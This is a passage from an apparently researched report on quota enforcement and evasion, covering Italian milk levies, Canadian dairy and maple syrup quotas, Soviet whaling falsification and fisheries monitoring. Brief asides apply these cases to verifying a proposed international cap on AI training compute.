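Italy was slow to apply the quota system. The Court of Justice ruled against it in June 1987 for failing to adopt the necessary laws, and the government adopted them only in 1989, after the Commission had opened a second case. In 1993 the EU raised Italy's quota on condition that it enforced the rules from then on. Commission officials visited 18 regions, which produced three-quarters of the country's milk, and concluded in 1995 that Italy was broadly complying.

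Italy then exceeded its national quota every year until 2009, according to the European Commission. Agence Europe's *Milk producers will be levied an additional EUR 289 million* reports an excess of 398,000 tonnes and a levy of €142 million for 2000/01. Italy produced roughly 10 million tonnes, so it was about 4 percent over quota that year. OPEC exceeded its quota in 96 percent of periods, so Italy broke its limit more often, but Italy's excess in 2000/01 was less than half OPEC's average of 10 percent.

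Part of the pressure arose because the EU based the quotas on past production, and Italy had always produced less milk than it consumed. Italian farmers therefore had to hold back production in a country that imported milk, which made the limit hard to defend. By 2006/07 Italy accounted for about 80 percent of the total amount by which countries exceeded their quotas.

The levy should have made the extra milk unprofitable, but farmers seldom paid it. The auditors examined nine countries for the report that Cronin describes and found the worst problems in Italy and Spain, where only a fraction of milk buyers collected the levy. The Commission recovered the unpaid levy by reducing its advances to the two governments. The auditors objected that, unless the governments took corrective action, this was "equivalent to a national subsidy to the milk producers".

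In 2003 the EU's governments approved a special arrangement for the levies Italy owed for 1995/96 to 2001/02, which the Court of Justice of the European Union puts at €1.386 billion. Italy paid the EU over three years through deductions from its farm funds. Its farmers then had up to 14 years to repay the state, without interest.

Most farmers with small debts accepted the offer. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the Council* (2019) counts 15,431 who joined at the start, owing €345 million, or about €22,000 each. Of those with an instalment due in 2017, 99 percent paid it on time. But some 8,000 farmers with larger excesses did not join, and they owed around €1 billion, or about €125,000 each.

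The table shows the part of the levy for the whole period that farmers had not paid. The 2015 figures are Commission estimates that Blitz Quotidiano reported.

| Italian levies for 1995/96 to 2008/09 | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by the Italian state to the EU | €2.305 billion | 100% |
| Not recovered from farmers by early 2015 | €1.752 billion | 76% |
| Still due from farmers in early 2015, outside the 14-year plan | €1.343 billion | 58% |
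| Still due at the end of 2017, outside the instalment schemes | €1.283 billion | 56% |

The difference between the second and third rows is money that the Commission thought Italy had written off or that farmers were repaying over 14 years. In nearly three years, the debt outside the schemes fell by only about €60 million.

The Commission took Italy to court and won on 24 January 2018. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Sentenza della Corte (Quarta Sezione) del 24 gennaio 2018* (2018), the ruling in case C-433/15, found that Italy had not ensured that the levy was charged to the farmers responsible, that they or their buyers paid on time, or that officials pursued those who did not pay. According to Eunews, the judges criticised Italy for going more than 12 years without adequate legal and administrative means of recovering the money.

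The ruling imposed legal costs but no fine. The Commission would have had to bring another case to obtain a fine, and in March 2022 it was still monitoring Italy's compliance. ANSA (2018) reported that Italy had €1.255 billion left to recover at the time of the judgment but could demand only €796 million immediately, because farmers were contesting the rest in court.

Italy is still negotiating with its debtors more than a decade after the quotas ended. Its budget law for 2026 lets farmers who settle spread their payments over ten years, according to Ratio Agricoltura's *Legge di bilancio 2026* (2026). They can leave disputed debts out of the settlement and ask for a reduction of up to 15 percent, raised from 10 percent. Farmers who paid on time got no such reduction. Once a farmer signs, the state suspends forced collection and stops deducting the debt from the farmer's EU subsidies.

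### Whether the milk existed

Some farmers denied that Italian cows had produced all the milk in the official figures. The European Ombudsman summarises allegations that middlemen had passed off imported milk as Italian and that manufacturers had made dairy products from subsidised milk powder meant for animals. If they had also recorded the imported milk and the powder as milk from Italian farms, farmers would have owed levies on milk their cows never produced.

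An Italian commission of inquiry raised similar doubts in 1997. The government postponed the final accounts for two quota years and rechecked production farm by farm. In the meantime, it kept the levies that dairies had already withheld frozen at the dairies, and farmers got some of the money back. The recount confirmed the production figures for 1995/96 and 1996/97 but found that Italy had undercounted its milk in 1997/98, raising that year's total from 9.4 million to 10.3 million tonnes.

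In 1998 the Commission also inspected selected milk traders in Germany, Austria and France and found no evidence that they had sent undeclared milk to Italy. When the Commission reported to the Ombudsman in May 1999, Italian financial police were still investigating whether buyers had relabelled foreign milk after it arrived.

Herd size is another check on declared production. If a region has too few cows to produce the milk its farms declare, some of the milk must have come from elsewhere. A group of farmers near Milan filed a complaint against AGEA, the agency that manages the levies. Blitz Quotidiano reports that Rome prosecutors investigated AGEA officials on suspicion of falsifying public documents. According to a judge, the officials had asked to change the criteria for counting potential dairy cows in order to justify their earlier mistakes. Looser criteria would make the herd look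 larger and the declared production more plausible. The Corte dei conti (2012), Italy's national audit court, had already noted that people in the Italian administration disputed the data.

These allegations cast more doubt on individual farmers' bills than on the amount by which Italy exceeded its quota. A farm-by-farm recount had found more milk than Italy first reported, though it covered only three of the fourteen years. There is also little sign that Italy hid milk to protect itself, as the Soviet government hid whale catches, since Italy's own figures repeatedly exposed it to large levies.

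Poor administration gave farmers further grounds to sue. When dairies had withheld more levy than the country owed, the state refunded the difference, and a 2003 Italian law gave priority to farmers who were up to date with their payments. In January 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that EU rules had not allowed this priority in 2005/06. *Quote latte 2005-2006* (Bizzotto, 2022), a question to the Commission from an Italian member of the European Parliament, argued that all the levy years were now effectively void. The Commission did not accept this in its reply and referred to the 2018 judgment.

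### Unable or unwilling

Weak administration may explain part of Italy's failure to collect the money, but some decisions were deliberate. The Commission's 2019 report refers to the administration's "incapacity" to recover debts outside the instalment schemes, and a state cannot easily collect from thousands of farmers who are all going to court. But in 2010 the government chose to give farmers an extra six months to pay that year's instalment, which the Commission declared illegal aid. Italy fought that ruling in court until it lost in 2017.

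The political incentives favoured leniency. Over fourteen years, €2.305 billion comes to about €165 million a year, or less than €3 per inhabitant. Few taxpayers would notice that, but a farmer who owed €125,000 had good reason to protest, sue and vote on the issue. The farmers who obeyed the rules also lost out. The farmers' union Coldiretti, quoted by Eunews, blamed a few hundred debtors for unfair competition with the great majority of Italy's 32,000 dairy farmers and accused the authorities of years of mistakes, delays and indulgence.

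The EU could deduct the levy from Italy's subsidies, which protected the EU's budget but made the quota system easier for Italy to ignore. The EU received its money whether or not the farmers paid, so farmers who overproduced had no reason to stop.

### Canada: quota as property

Canadian milk boards penalize overproduction by withholding payment, so there is no fine for farmers to refuse to pay. Farmers sell their milk through a provincial marketing board, which sells it to dairies and pays the farmers. The tanker driver measures and samples the milk at each farm. Boards set quotas in kilograms of butterfat a day, and one kilogram is roughly what one cow produces. Because a herd's output varies from day to day, farmers may go over or under their quota by a limited number of days' production. Beyond that, the board pays nothing for the extra milk and still deducts charges such as transport.

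Farmers also have a financial interest in the system's survival, because they can sell their quotas. Ontario, Quebec and the Maritime provinces cap the price at 24,000 Canadian dollars per kilogram of butterfat a day, and quota has sold for much more in some western provinces. At the capped price, a farm with 100 cows needs about $2.4 million of quota, and many farmers borrow to buy it. If others could freely sell milk without quota, or if the government abolished the system, the quota would lose most or all of its value. Quota holders therefore want the boards to catch cheats, and they lobby hard against reform. The price of quota also makes it very expensive to start a dairy farm.

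The quotas could not hold up the price without Canada's import controls. Canada lets in limited amounts of dairy products at low or no tariff. Above those amounts, the tariff is 241 percent on milk, 245.5 percent on cheese and 298.5 percent on butter. Suppose Canadian milk costs a dairy $1.00 a litre and American milk costs 60 cents before the tariff. The tariff raises the price of the American milk to $2.05, so the dairy buys from the board.

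Consumers pay for this through higher prices, which hit poorer families hardest because they spend a larger share of their income on food. But the cost to each household is small compared with what a dairy farmer could lose. The same imbalance favoured leniency in Italy, but in Canada it favours strict enforcement, because the farmers with the most at stake own quota and want to protect its price.

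Exporting countries have challenged the import controls. Under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, the United States won a case in 2021 over how Canada allocated its low-tariff imports, then lost a second in 2023. New Zealand won a similar case under a Pacific trade agreement in 2023 and settled with Canada in July 2025.

Donald Trump repeatedly attacked Canada's dairy tariffs in 2025. That June, the Canadian Parliament passed Bill C-202, which forbids the foreign minister from agreeing in trade talks to lower these tariffs or to let in more dairy products, poultry or eggs at the low tariff rate. The North American trade agreement was due for a joint review in July 2026, and American officials had made access to Canada's dairy market one of their demands. Parliament could still repeal the law, but the government can no longer quietly trade away the farmers' protection.

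### Maple syrup: a product that keeps

Quebec has a similar system for maple syrup, which is much harder to police. The province makes around 70 percent of the world's supply. Its producers have had quotas since 2004 and must sell bulk syrup through their own organisation, which stores the surplus from good years in a reserve. They may sell small containers directly to consumers.

Syrup keeps for years in a sealed barrel and is worth several dollars a kilogram. A producer with too much can therefore wait to sell it to an unlicensed buyer, or drive it to New Brunswick, where Quebec's rules do not apply. The organisation has sent inspectors and guards to producers' farms, seized syrup and sought heavy financial penalties. Some producers openly defied it for years, arguing that they should be free to sell what they made.

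Thieves also stole syrup that the organisation had already counted. In 2011 and 2012, they took about 3,000 tonnes, worth $18.7 million, from a warehouse that held part of the reserve. They drained the barrels, refilled some with water and sold the syrup through dealers, including one in New Brunswick. The organisation discovered the theft only when an inspector checked the stock in the summer of 2012. The ringleader, Richard Vallières, received an eight-year prison sentence. In 2022 the Supreme Court of Canada restored his fine of about $9 million, which was based on what he had been paid for the syrup.

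Like producers who sell over quota, the syrup thieves needed buyers who would not ask where the syrup came from. Raw milk would have spoiled long before anyone could sell 3,000 tonnes of it in secret.

### When governments enforce a compute cap at home

Under the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, each member state would enforce the compute cap within its own borders. A government could know how much compute a domestic company had used and still let it exceed the cap, as Italy did with farmers whose excess milk it had on record. It would have a stronger motive than Italy had if it thought the company's models were important to national security. Foreign inspectors could report the violation, but they would depend on that government to stop the training run. Other members could demand compensation, perhaps by withholding money as the EU did. But if the government paid on the company's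 behalf, the company would have no more reason to stop than Italy's farmers had.

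## Soviet whaling: a state that falsified its catch

Italy's own milk figures showed year after year that it had exceeded its quota. The Soviet Union also kept accurate figures on the whales it killed, but it classified them as secret and sent false ones abroad. Its large-scale illegal whaling began in 1948 and lasted about three decades. The outside world did not learn the size of the catch until late 1993, when the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov told a conference in Texas. Yulia Ivashchenko, Phillip Clapham and others have since reconstructed the true catch from secret reports and interviews with former whalers.

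### One limit for many species

In 1946 fifteen nations, including the Soviet Union, signed a convention that created the International Whaling Commission (IWC). The IWC set a yearly limit for the Antarctic, the richest hunting ground. As Ivashchenko and Clapham explain in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, this was a single total in "blue whale units", based on how much oil each species yields:

1 blue whale = 2 fin whales = 2.5 humpbacks = 6 sei whales.

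A fleet could fill its units with any of these species, so the total did little to protect the ones that were running out. Separate rules banned killing right whales, nursing mothers and whales below a minimum length.

The convention did not allow the IWC to divide the total among countries, and its members called the resulting race between fleets "the Whaling Olympics". From 1958 the five main whaling nations negotiated shares among themselves. For 1962 they settled on 33 percent for Japan, 32 for Norway, 20 for the Soviet Union, 9 for the United Kingdom and 6 for the Netherlands.

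Any member could exempt itself from an IWC decision by objecting within 90 days, and several did when the IWC lowered the total catch limit or protected blue whales. Norway and the Netherlands left the convention for a few years during the dispute over shares. With no agreed total, countries set their own limits, and in 1959–60 they caught 15,512 units, compared with an earlier limit of 14,500. The IWC's scientists had been warning since the mid-1950s that the limit was too high, so even countries that obeyed the rules had been killing too many whales for years. The IWC finally cut the limit to 9,000 units for 1963–64 and 4,500 for 1965–66.

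### Targets that rewarded excess

Soviet crews worked to monthly and yearly production targets that state planners set for each fleet. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell (2011), in *Soviet Illegal Whaling*, report that crews earned a 25 percent bonus for meeting a target and 60 percent for beating it by a fifth. Planners often raised the next target to match what a fleet had just produced. The *Sovetskaya Rossiya* fleet had a target of 128,500 tonnes for 1961–62 and produced 141,939. Its next target was 138,150 tonnes, and it produced 153,985.

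The main target measured the weight of the whales caught, not the oil or meat they yielded. A carcass that rotted on the way to the factory ship still counted in full, even if the crew threw it overboard.

As whales grew scarce, fleets could not meet their targets legally. In 1966 the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet killed 6,006 whales in the North Pacific, 73 percent of them illegally, and still missed its target.

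### Two sets of records

The crew or a scientist filled in a form for each whale, called a whale passport, with its true species, length, sex and place of death. The fleet's inspector and an officer called the engineer of whaling then prepared a second version for foreigners. They deleted calves and nursing mothers, and recorded many protected whales as permitted ones, so a blue whale might be listed as a fin whale. They sometimes added half a metre or a metre to the length of a whale that was slightly too short. This raised its calculated weight, so they compensated by reducing the recorded lengths of some larger whales. The fisheries ministry in Moscow combined the fleets' figures before they went to the international statistics bureau.

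The convention required an inspector on every factory ship but let each country appoint its own. Soviet inspectors worked for the ministry that ran the whaling and received the same production bonuses as the crew. A 1967 inspection report described their main task as being to help meet the state's targets and to reduce violations. Clapham and Ivashchenko write in *A Whale of a Deception* that the fleet commander Alexei Solyanik, who won the country's highest honours for his catches, had his son as a whaling inspector.

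A few inspectors tried to enforce the rules. In 1968 one cabled Moscow that the *Vladivostok* fleet was killing bowhead whales, a protected species, but the ministry let the hunt go on for another two weeks. His report listed 869 violations but only 91 fines, totalling 1,540 roubles, or less than 2 roubles per violation. The average employee of one fleet earned 3,600 roubles a year before bonuses, so a 25 percent bonus would be 900 roubles.

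### How many whales went unreported

Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales and did not report about 179,000 of them, or a third. The Antarctic figures below cover 1946 to 1986, and the North Pacific figures cover 1948 to 1979.

| Whales | Killed | Reported | Share of kill unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic: humpback | 48,721 | 2,710 | 94% |
| Antarctic: blue | 13,035 | 3,651 | 72% |
| Antarctic: sperm | 116,147 | 74,834 | 36% |
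| Antarctic: southern right | 3,368 | 4 | over 99% |
| Antarctic: fin | 44,960 | 52,931 | none (18% too many reported) |
| Antarctic: all species | 338,336 | 185,778 | 45% |
| North Pacific: all species | 195,783 | 169,615 | 13% |
| Total | 534,119 | 355,393 | 33% |

*Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*, by Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, reports that the North Pacific total includes an estimate for sperm whales in years without true records. The species figures in Ivashchenko and Clapham's own table add up to about 1,600 fewer whales than that total.

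The overall gap between actual and reported catches understates the falsification, because the Soviet Union also reported fin and sei whales it never caught, which offset some of the catches it hid. When catches are compared separately for each species and ocean, it hid about 190,000 whales and invented about 13,000.

The gap was widest for southern humpbacks. The IWC at first allowed an Antarctic catch of 1,250 a year and later cut the season to three days. Soviet fleets killed 25,474 humpbacks in two seasons, 1959–60 and 1960–61, according to Clapham, Mikhalev and colleagues in *Catches of Humpback Whales, Megaptera novaeangliae, by the Soviet Union*. Whaling stations on shore soon ran out of humpbacks. New Zealand's catch fell from 361 in 1960 to 32 in 1962, and its stations closed.

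The Soviet Union also far exceeded its overall quota. In 1962–63 it took 4,353 blue whale units, 45 percent more than its agreed share of about 3,000. In the four seasons from 1968–69 to 1971–72, it averaged about 2,450 units against a quota of less than 1,000. That was more than 140 percent over quota, compared with an average of 10 percent for OPEC.

The false figures also led the IWC to make a harmful decision. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed large numbers of small female sperm whales but reported them as males. The IWC concluded that whalers were killing too many males and lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to take more females, which were already severely depleted.

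### What outsiders suspected

Whalers from other countries saw Soviet ships hunting out of season in the early 1950s. The British whaler H. K. Salvesen tried to organise a boycott of the IWC's 1954 meeting in Moscow. In 1956, according to gCaptain's *The Soviets hunted whales to the brink of extinction*, the Soviet Union announced that it would build seven new factory ships, although big whales were becoming too scarce for the industry to make a profit. By 1961–62 the Soviet Union had four fleets in the Antarctic for a quota that two could have filled. Others may have assumed that a communist state didn't mind losing money.

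Soviet delegates had meanwhile been arguing for lower catch limits. At meetings in Norway in 1960, critics suggested that the delegates did so because only their competitors would obey the limits.

The most concrete evidence came from numbered steel tags that scientists fired into whales to track their movements. In 1962 the Soviet Union reported recovering two of these tags, one from a sperm whale and one from a fin whale, but records showed that scientists had fired both into humpbacks. The Australian biologist Graeme Chittleborough pointed this out in 1965. He had also calculated that humpbacks were dying much faster than the declared catches could explain, and concluded that someone was killing large numbers illegally. He did not name the country, and nobody at the IWC pursued the matter.

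IWC members avoided accusing the Soviet Union openly, partly because they feared it would walk out. The IWC's procedures also allowed members to report only their own violations, and whaling countries resisted any change. Some of them had violations to hide. Japanese coastal stations, for example, also falsified their catches, though on a smaller scale. Three independent scientists who assessed whale stocks for the IWC in the early 1960s found the Soviet data so strange that they left most of it out. This protected their calculations, but it did not lead to an investigation.

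### Delaying the observers

Norway proposed putting international observers on whaling ships in the mid-1950s. The Soviet Union first refused to discuss the idea while some whaling nations were outside the convention. It then wanted to wait until all five countries had ratified their shares of the catch, and after that it asked to renegotiate the shares. It also demanded that observers on its ships come from communist countries. Japan often supported the delays. The IWC agreed on draft rules in 1963, but that agreement expired unused in 1966. The scheme began in 1972.

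Under the observer scheme, the Soviet Union and Japan placed observers on each other's ships. Japan was buying Soviet whale meat, so some of its observers had reason to ignore violations. Crews distracted others with food and vodka. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* describes how catcher boats radioed ahead when they had an illegal whale. The factory ship had to keep the observer away for only about half an hour while the crew cut up the whale. Soviet whalers illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the scheme's first year. They also reported three small minke whales as two larger ones.

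### Observers or a lack of whales

Large-scale unreported whaling stopped when the observers arrived, but by then far fewer whales were left to catch. For humpbacks, scarcity explains the fall in catches better than the observers' arrival does. The Soviet humpback catch in the Southern Hemisphere fell from 12,945 in 1959–60 to 929 in 1967–68 and 2 the next season, four years before the observers came. The last drop is so sudden that a change of hunting ground or a gap in the records may have contributed. Legal protection is an unlikely cause, because the fleets had ignored it since 1963.

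The rest of the Antarctic catch suggests that observers mattered. In 1971–72, the last season without them, Soviet fleets still took 2,134 blue whale units, more than twice their quota. They also killed 11,221 sperm whales, which did not count towards the units, up from 5,441 three years earlier. So they were still finding plenty of whales to take illegally. A secret Soviet report from the 1961–62 season had predicted that international inspection would end the illegal catches, which then made up 60 percent of the Antarctic total.

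Other changes in 1972 make it hard to isolate the observers' effect. The IWC replaced the blue whale unit in the Antarctic with a limit for each species, and falling catches made the expensive fleets harder to justify. Scarcity probably ended the killing of humpbacks, and observers ended most of the remaining excess catch.

### Forty-five years of secrecy

At its peak the industry had seven fleets, and each of the largest employed more than 1,000 people. Thousands of people therefore saw illegal catches, although many may not have known or cared which whales the rules protected. Whaling jobs paid unusually well, and crews could go ashore in foreign ports only in small supervised groups. Officials told anyone who asked that every other country was cheating too. In 1965 a Soviet newspaper exposed Solyanik's mistreatment of his crews but did not mention his illegal catches.

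People who did object had nobody to turn to. The biologist Yuri Mikhalev complained to the authorities, who stopped his pay for eight months. He and several colleagues later met the fisheries minister, Alexander Ishkov, and warned him there would be no whales left for their grandchildren. Mikhalev recalls Ishkov replying, "Your grandchildren aren't the ones who can remove me from my job!"

The rules required scientists to destroy the whale passports after a few months, usually by burning them. The biologist Dmitry Tormosov secretly kept more than 57,000, which covered 15 years of one fleet's catches. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, a South African scientist needed data on right whale fetuses but had very few to study. An American colleague mentioned this to Yablokov, who was then an adviser to President Boris Yeltsin, and Yablokov offered data on several hundred. Right whales had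 been off limits to whalers since 1935, so that number made sense only if the whales had been killed illegally.

After Yablokov's speech the following year, Tormosov, Mikhalev and other biologists helped correct the official record. According to the foreword to Berzin's memoir, *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* (2008), some of those responsible for the illegal whaling had destroyed much of the evidence.

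### If a state hides its own training runs

A government that wanted to exceed a compute cap could likewise have its own inspectors approve false figures. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would guard against this by sending both American and Chinese inspectors to approved training runs. But they could not inspect a data centre they did not know about, and the whaling record gives little reason to expect an insider to reveal it quickly.

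Supporters of whistleblowing can reply that secrets are harder to keep today. A large data centre stays in one place for years, where satellites can photograph it, whereas a whale caught on the open sea was gone in half an hour. An employee can also send documents abroad in seconds, and California's SB 53 protects some AI company employees who report serious dangers. But such a law protects employees from their company, and would do little for an engineer whose own government had ordered the secret work. Foreign intelligence would help more, provided the treaty obliged its members to investigate the findings.

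## Catch documents, cameras and satellites in fisheries

Soviet whalers left a third of their kill unreported, and fishing fleets still hide a good deal of their catch. Regulators have tried to find it with documents that follow fish to market, cameras on deck and satellites. Cameras have greatly changed what crews report, but they work only on boats regulators already know about.

### How much catch goes unreported

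The most cited worldwide estimate, from *Estimating the Worldwide Extent of Illegal Fishing* (Agnew, Pearce and colleagues, 2009), is that illegal and unreported catches total 11 to 26 million tonnes a year, worth $10 billion to $23.5 billion. It leaves out fish that crews throw overboard.

Hidden catches aren't weighed, so the team combined estimates for 292 fisheries in the waters of 54 countries and on the high seas. The evidence came from patrols, comparisons of declared catches with trade figures or scientific surveys, and experts' opinions. For each fishery, the team set a low and a high estimate of the hidden catch as a percentage of the reported catch, which gave a total of 5.1 to 12.0 million tonnes a year for 2000 to 2003. These fisheries made up 46 percent of the world's reported catch, and the team scaled the total up to the whole world by assuming that fleets elsewhere hide fish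 at the same rate.

In the fisheries studied, the midpoint of the two estimates of hidden catch is 22 percent of the reported catch, or 18 percent of everything caught. Hidden catches were 37 percent of reported catches off West Africa, but only 4 percent in the southwest Pacific. Countries with weaker government and more corruption had more illegal fishing, while the price of the fish made no significant difference. Tighter controls seem to have worked in some places. Illegal and unreported cod in the Barents Sea fell from 50 to 20 percent of the reported catch after the surrounding countries began inspecting landings together.

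Later research has not settled whether the problem is shrinking. *Review of Studies Estimating IUU Fishing and the Methodologies Utilized*, written for the United Nations' food agency, found 44 studies that estimated illegal catches in some way. *Estimating illegal fishing from enforcement officers* says that many such studies rely on trade data, which are often poor and hard to convert into the weight of whole fish. *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets* suggests that illegal fishing may have peaked between the late 1990s and the 2000s. It estimates the illicit seafood trade at 8.4 to 15.4 million tonnes a year for 2015 to 2019. Both ends of that range are lower than Agnew's, but the ranges overlap, and the newer one measures fish diverted into illicit trade and uses a different method, so the difference is not evidence of a decline. Estimated by the newer method, the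 trade was slightly smaller in 2005 to 2014.

### Bluefin tuna and the papers that follow it

Atlantic bluefin tuna can sell for thousands of dollars a fish, mostly in Japan. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), whose members are fishing states and the EU, sets the total allowable catch. For 2007 it allowed 29,500 tonnes from the eastern Atlantic and the Mediterranean. A US government statement from that year, *European Community Bluefin Tuna plan is inadequate to recover species*, called this nearly twice what ICCAT's scientists supported.

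Boats caught far more than even that. ICCAT's scientists later estimated the 2007 catch at about 61,000 tonnes, 107 percent over the limit, based on the number of vessels at work and how much such vessels usually caught. Agnew and colleagues cite ICCAT's estimate that 28,600 tonnes of that catch, or 47 percent, went unreported. The 32,400 tonnes that crews did report were still 10 percent over the limit.

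An estimate based on boats' usual catches is rough, but the fleet was clearly big enough to exceed the limit. The conservation group WWF counted 617 purse seiners, boats that surround a whole school with a net, and calculated that they could catch 54,783 tonnes a year. The limit for 2008 was 28,500 tonnes, and scientists had advised 15,000.

Bluefin are also unusually hard to count. Purse seine crews usually move the fish alive into floating cages and tow them to farms, which fatten them for months before slaughter. Nobody can weigh a live school, and a farm with too many fish can claim that the extra weight is growth.

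ICCAT responded with a 2007 recommendation that set up a bluefin catch documentation programme, under which a document accompanies the tuna from the catch through the farm to the final buyer. Governments have to validate each step, and importing countries should refuse tuna without valid papers. Since Japan bought most of the fish, its customs officers could stop undocumented tuna from many countries' fleets. ICCAT also put independent observers on purse seiners and at farms, and later required farms to film the fish with paired cameras as they entered the cages. An analyst can use the footage to count the fish and measure their length, and then calculate their weight.

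Meanwhile ICCAT cut the limit to 13,500 tonnes for 2010, below the level its scientists had advised three years earlier. Its members were under pressure because Monaco had proposed banning all international trade in the species. That proposal failed in March 2010, but another could have followed. Reported catches fell below the new limit, and ICCAT's scientists believed that unreported ones had fallen sharply too. The stock then recovered enough for ICCAT to raise the limit to 28,200 tonnes for 2018 and 40,570 for 2023. In 2021 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved the species from "endangered" to "least concern".

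It is hard to say how much the documents contributed to this, because ICCAT lowered the catch limit, shortened the season, reduced the fleet and tightened the paperwork all within a few years, and some good spawning years also helped.

Smuggling continued anyway. In October 2018 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced that an operation led by Spain's Civil Guard had led to 79 arrests and the seizure of more than 80 tonnes of bluefin. The network brought tuna to Spain from Italian and Maltese waters. Europol thought the illegal trade was twice as large as the legal one, which it put at 1,250 tonnes a year. That implies an illegal trade of 2,500 tonnes, or about 9 percent of the 2018 catch limit. This is far less than the excess in 2007, though it covers only the trade that one investigation found. In 2020 the European Commission began proceedings against Malta for failing to control its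 tuna farms, where fish from many boats end up in the same cages.

### British Columbia's cameras

Documents can trace the fish a boat sells but not those it throws back. Tracking these discards was the main problem on Canada's Pacific coast. Boats fishing for halibut, sablefish and other species that live near the seabed also catch rockfish, which usually die when hauled to the surface. Before 2006, crews with a sablefish licence had to throw back rockfish, crews with a rockfish licence had to throw back sablefish, and neither had any reason to report how many.

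In 2006 the government gave each boat a quota for every important species, let boats trade these quotas, and required crews to keep all the rockfish they caught. It also had to know what fish the crews threw overboard. *Validation of Catch Estimates for Select Species* (Gravelle, 2015) describes how the system works for boats that fish with hooks or traps.

The skipper notifies the authorities before leaving port. At sea, he records the place and time of each haul, and how many fish of each species the crew kept or discarded. Sensors on the winch and hydraulics switch on the cameras whenever gear comes up, and a satellite receiver logs the boat's position every ten seconds. When the boat returns, an independent observer weighs the landed catch, counts the fish of most species the boat was not targeting, and collects the logbook and the hard drive.

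A contractor then checks all the sensor data for hauls missing from the logbook. It picks about 10 percent of the hauls at random, and a reviewer counts the fish on the video. Software compares this count with the logbook's and scores the logbook from 0 to 10. If the logbook lists 20 fish and the video shows 25, the score is 8. For counts of 30 or more, the score depends on the percentage difference, and a difference above 50 percent scores 0.

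If the logbook passes, it becomes the official record for the whole trip, including the 90 percent of hauls that nobody watched. If it fails badly, the case goes to a review board. The board may only warn the skipper, or it may order a review of all the video and replace his figures with the result. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *The commercial groundfish integration program* confirms that the skipper pays for the full review. The board can also recommend prosecution or make him carry a human observer on later trips at his own expense.

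The skipper has to finish his logbook without knowing which 10 percent of his hauls the contractor will review. If he makes ten hauls on a trip and falsifies one, the contractor has a 10 percent chance of choosing it. If he does this on every trip and makes five trips a year, about the fleet's average, the chance that the contractor picks at least one false entry that year is 41 percent. If he falsifies half his hauls, it is 97 percent. Large-scale cheating is therefore likely to be detected within a season, but occasional cheating may go unnoticed for years. A skipper could also misreport within the tolerances, since a difference of up to 10 percent on a large count still scores 9.

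The audit is cheap compared with the alternatives. *Catch Accounting using Integrated Monitoring and an Audit Approach* (Stebbins, 2011) gives the audit's cost and the extra cost of the other methods. The table converts these into Canadian dollars and shares of the catch's value.

| Method | Cost per day at sea | Share of the value of landed fish |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, with 10% of hauls reviewed | about $200 | about 3% |
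| Cameras, with all hauls reviewed | about $500 | about 7.5% |
| Human observer on board | about $800 | about 12% |

The audit costs the fleet roughly $2.2 million a year, based on about 11,000 days at sea. Stebbins worked for the contractor that runs the system, so he had an interest in presenting it favorably.

Crews could still try to cheat the cameras by keeping a fish in view of them and later eating it, using it as bait or dumping it. Stanley, Olsen and Fedoruk (2009), in *Independent Validation of the Accuracy of Yelloweye Rockfish Catch Estimates*, tested for this with one rockfish species and, according to Gravelle, found the official figures accurate. But they worried that skippers might block a lens or turn off the equipment to prevent review of particular hauls.

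Gravelle investigated this with data from 1,028 trips in 2011 and 2012. Reviewers had replaced 104 hauls that had unusable video with others from the same trips. On six trips the equipment had failed completely. She concluded that the sample was still representative and that the system gave good figures in most cases for the four species she studied. Stanley supervised her thesis, so the two checks are not fully independent. Gravelle also found that video results for another 22 trips were missing from the government's database, probably because an upload had failed or someone had deleted them by accident.

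Others want more checking. The Nature Conservancy's *Accurately estimating catch* (2025) recommends that international fisheries bodies monitor every boat and review at least 20 percent of fishing activity. *In Deep Trouble*, by the Canadian campaign group Pacific Wild, criticises the monitoring of British Columbia's trawlers, on which cameras replaced human observers in 2020 because of the pandemic. Reviewers normally watch only 10 percent of the footage.

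### What New Zealand crews reported once cameras were aboard

New Zealand began a wider rollout of cameras on fishing vessels in August 2023, and by April 2024, 127 vessels had some form of camera monitoring. The public broadcaster RNZ (2024) compared reports from 2018 until the cameras were installed with reports made since then.

| What crews reported | Change after cameras |
|---|---|
| Dolphin captures | sevenfold |
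| Albatross captures and other interactions | more than threefold |
| Volume of fish discarded | up 46% |
| Number of fish species in the catch | up 34% |

Otago Daily Times' *Dolphin reports soar as cameras increase* puts the rise in reported dolphin captures at six times. Newsroom's *Govt urged to protect seabirds on the brink of extinction* (2024) notes that the albatross figures came from fishers' own reports, not the camera footage. Crews had probably been leaving most of the dolphins they caught out of their reports, rather than catching seven times as many as before. The head of the industry group Seafood New Zealand suggested that the cameras might be prompting fishers to report more carefully.

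Dolphin captures are rare, so a few incidents can change the ratio a great deal, and the fleet may have fished in different places in the two periods. An earlier study by Fisheries New Zealand, the government regulator, gives a smaller but more reliable figure. In a pilot programme, boats fishing with long lines of hooks near the seabed reported seabird captures 1.6 times as often with cameras as without. Across the whole fleet, the ratio was 2.2.

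The cameras may encourage accurate reporting even when nobody watches the video. In Fisheries New Zealand's *Protected species capture interactions* (2023), crews with cameras reported about as many captures as statistical models predicted, even when their footage hadn't been reviewed. Crews with neither a camera nor an observer reported fewer than predicted, although those predictions seem to have been too high. Presumably the crews with cameras reported honestly because someone might review the footage later, and they would probably notice if nobody ever did.

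Human observers have a similar effect on reporting. Neilson (2020), in *New Zealand commercial long-line fishers nine times more likely to report bycatch*, describes official findings that longline crews were nine times more likely to report unwanted catches when an observer was on board. But an observer can be on only one boat at a time, and crews know when no observer is aboard.

### Fishing differently with an observer aboard

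This matters most where officials use a few observed trips to estimate what happens on the rest. In New England, groups of boats have shared tradable quotas for cod, flounder and similar fish since 2010. Observers went on between 14 and 32 percent of trips from 2010 to 2019, according to *Review of methodologies for detecting an observer effect in commercial fisheries data* (Duarte and Cadrin, 2024). Officials assumed that crews discarded fish at the same rate on trips without observers.

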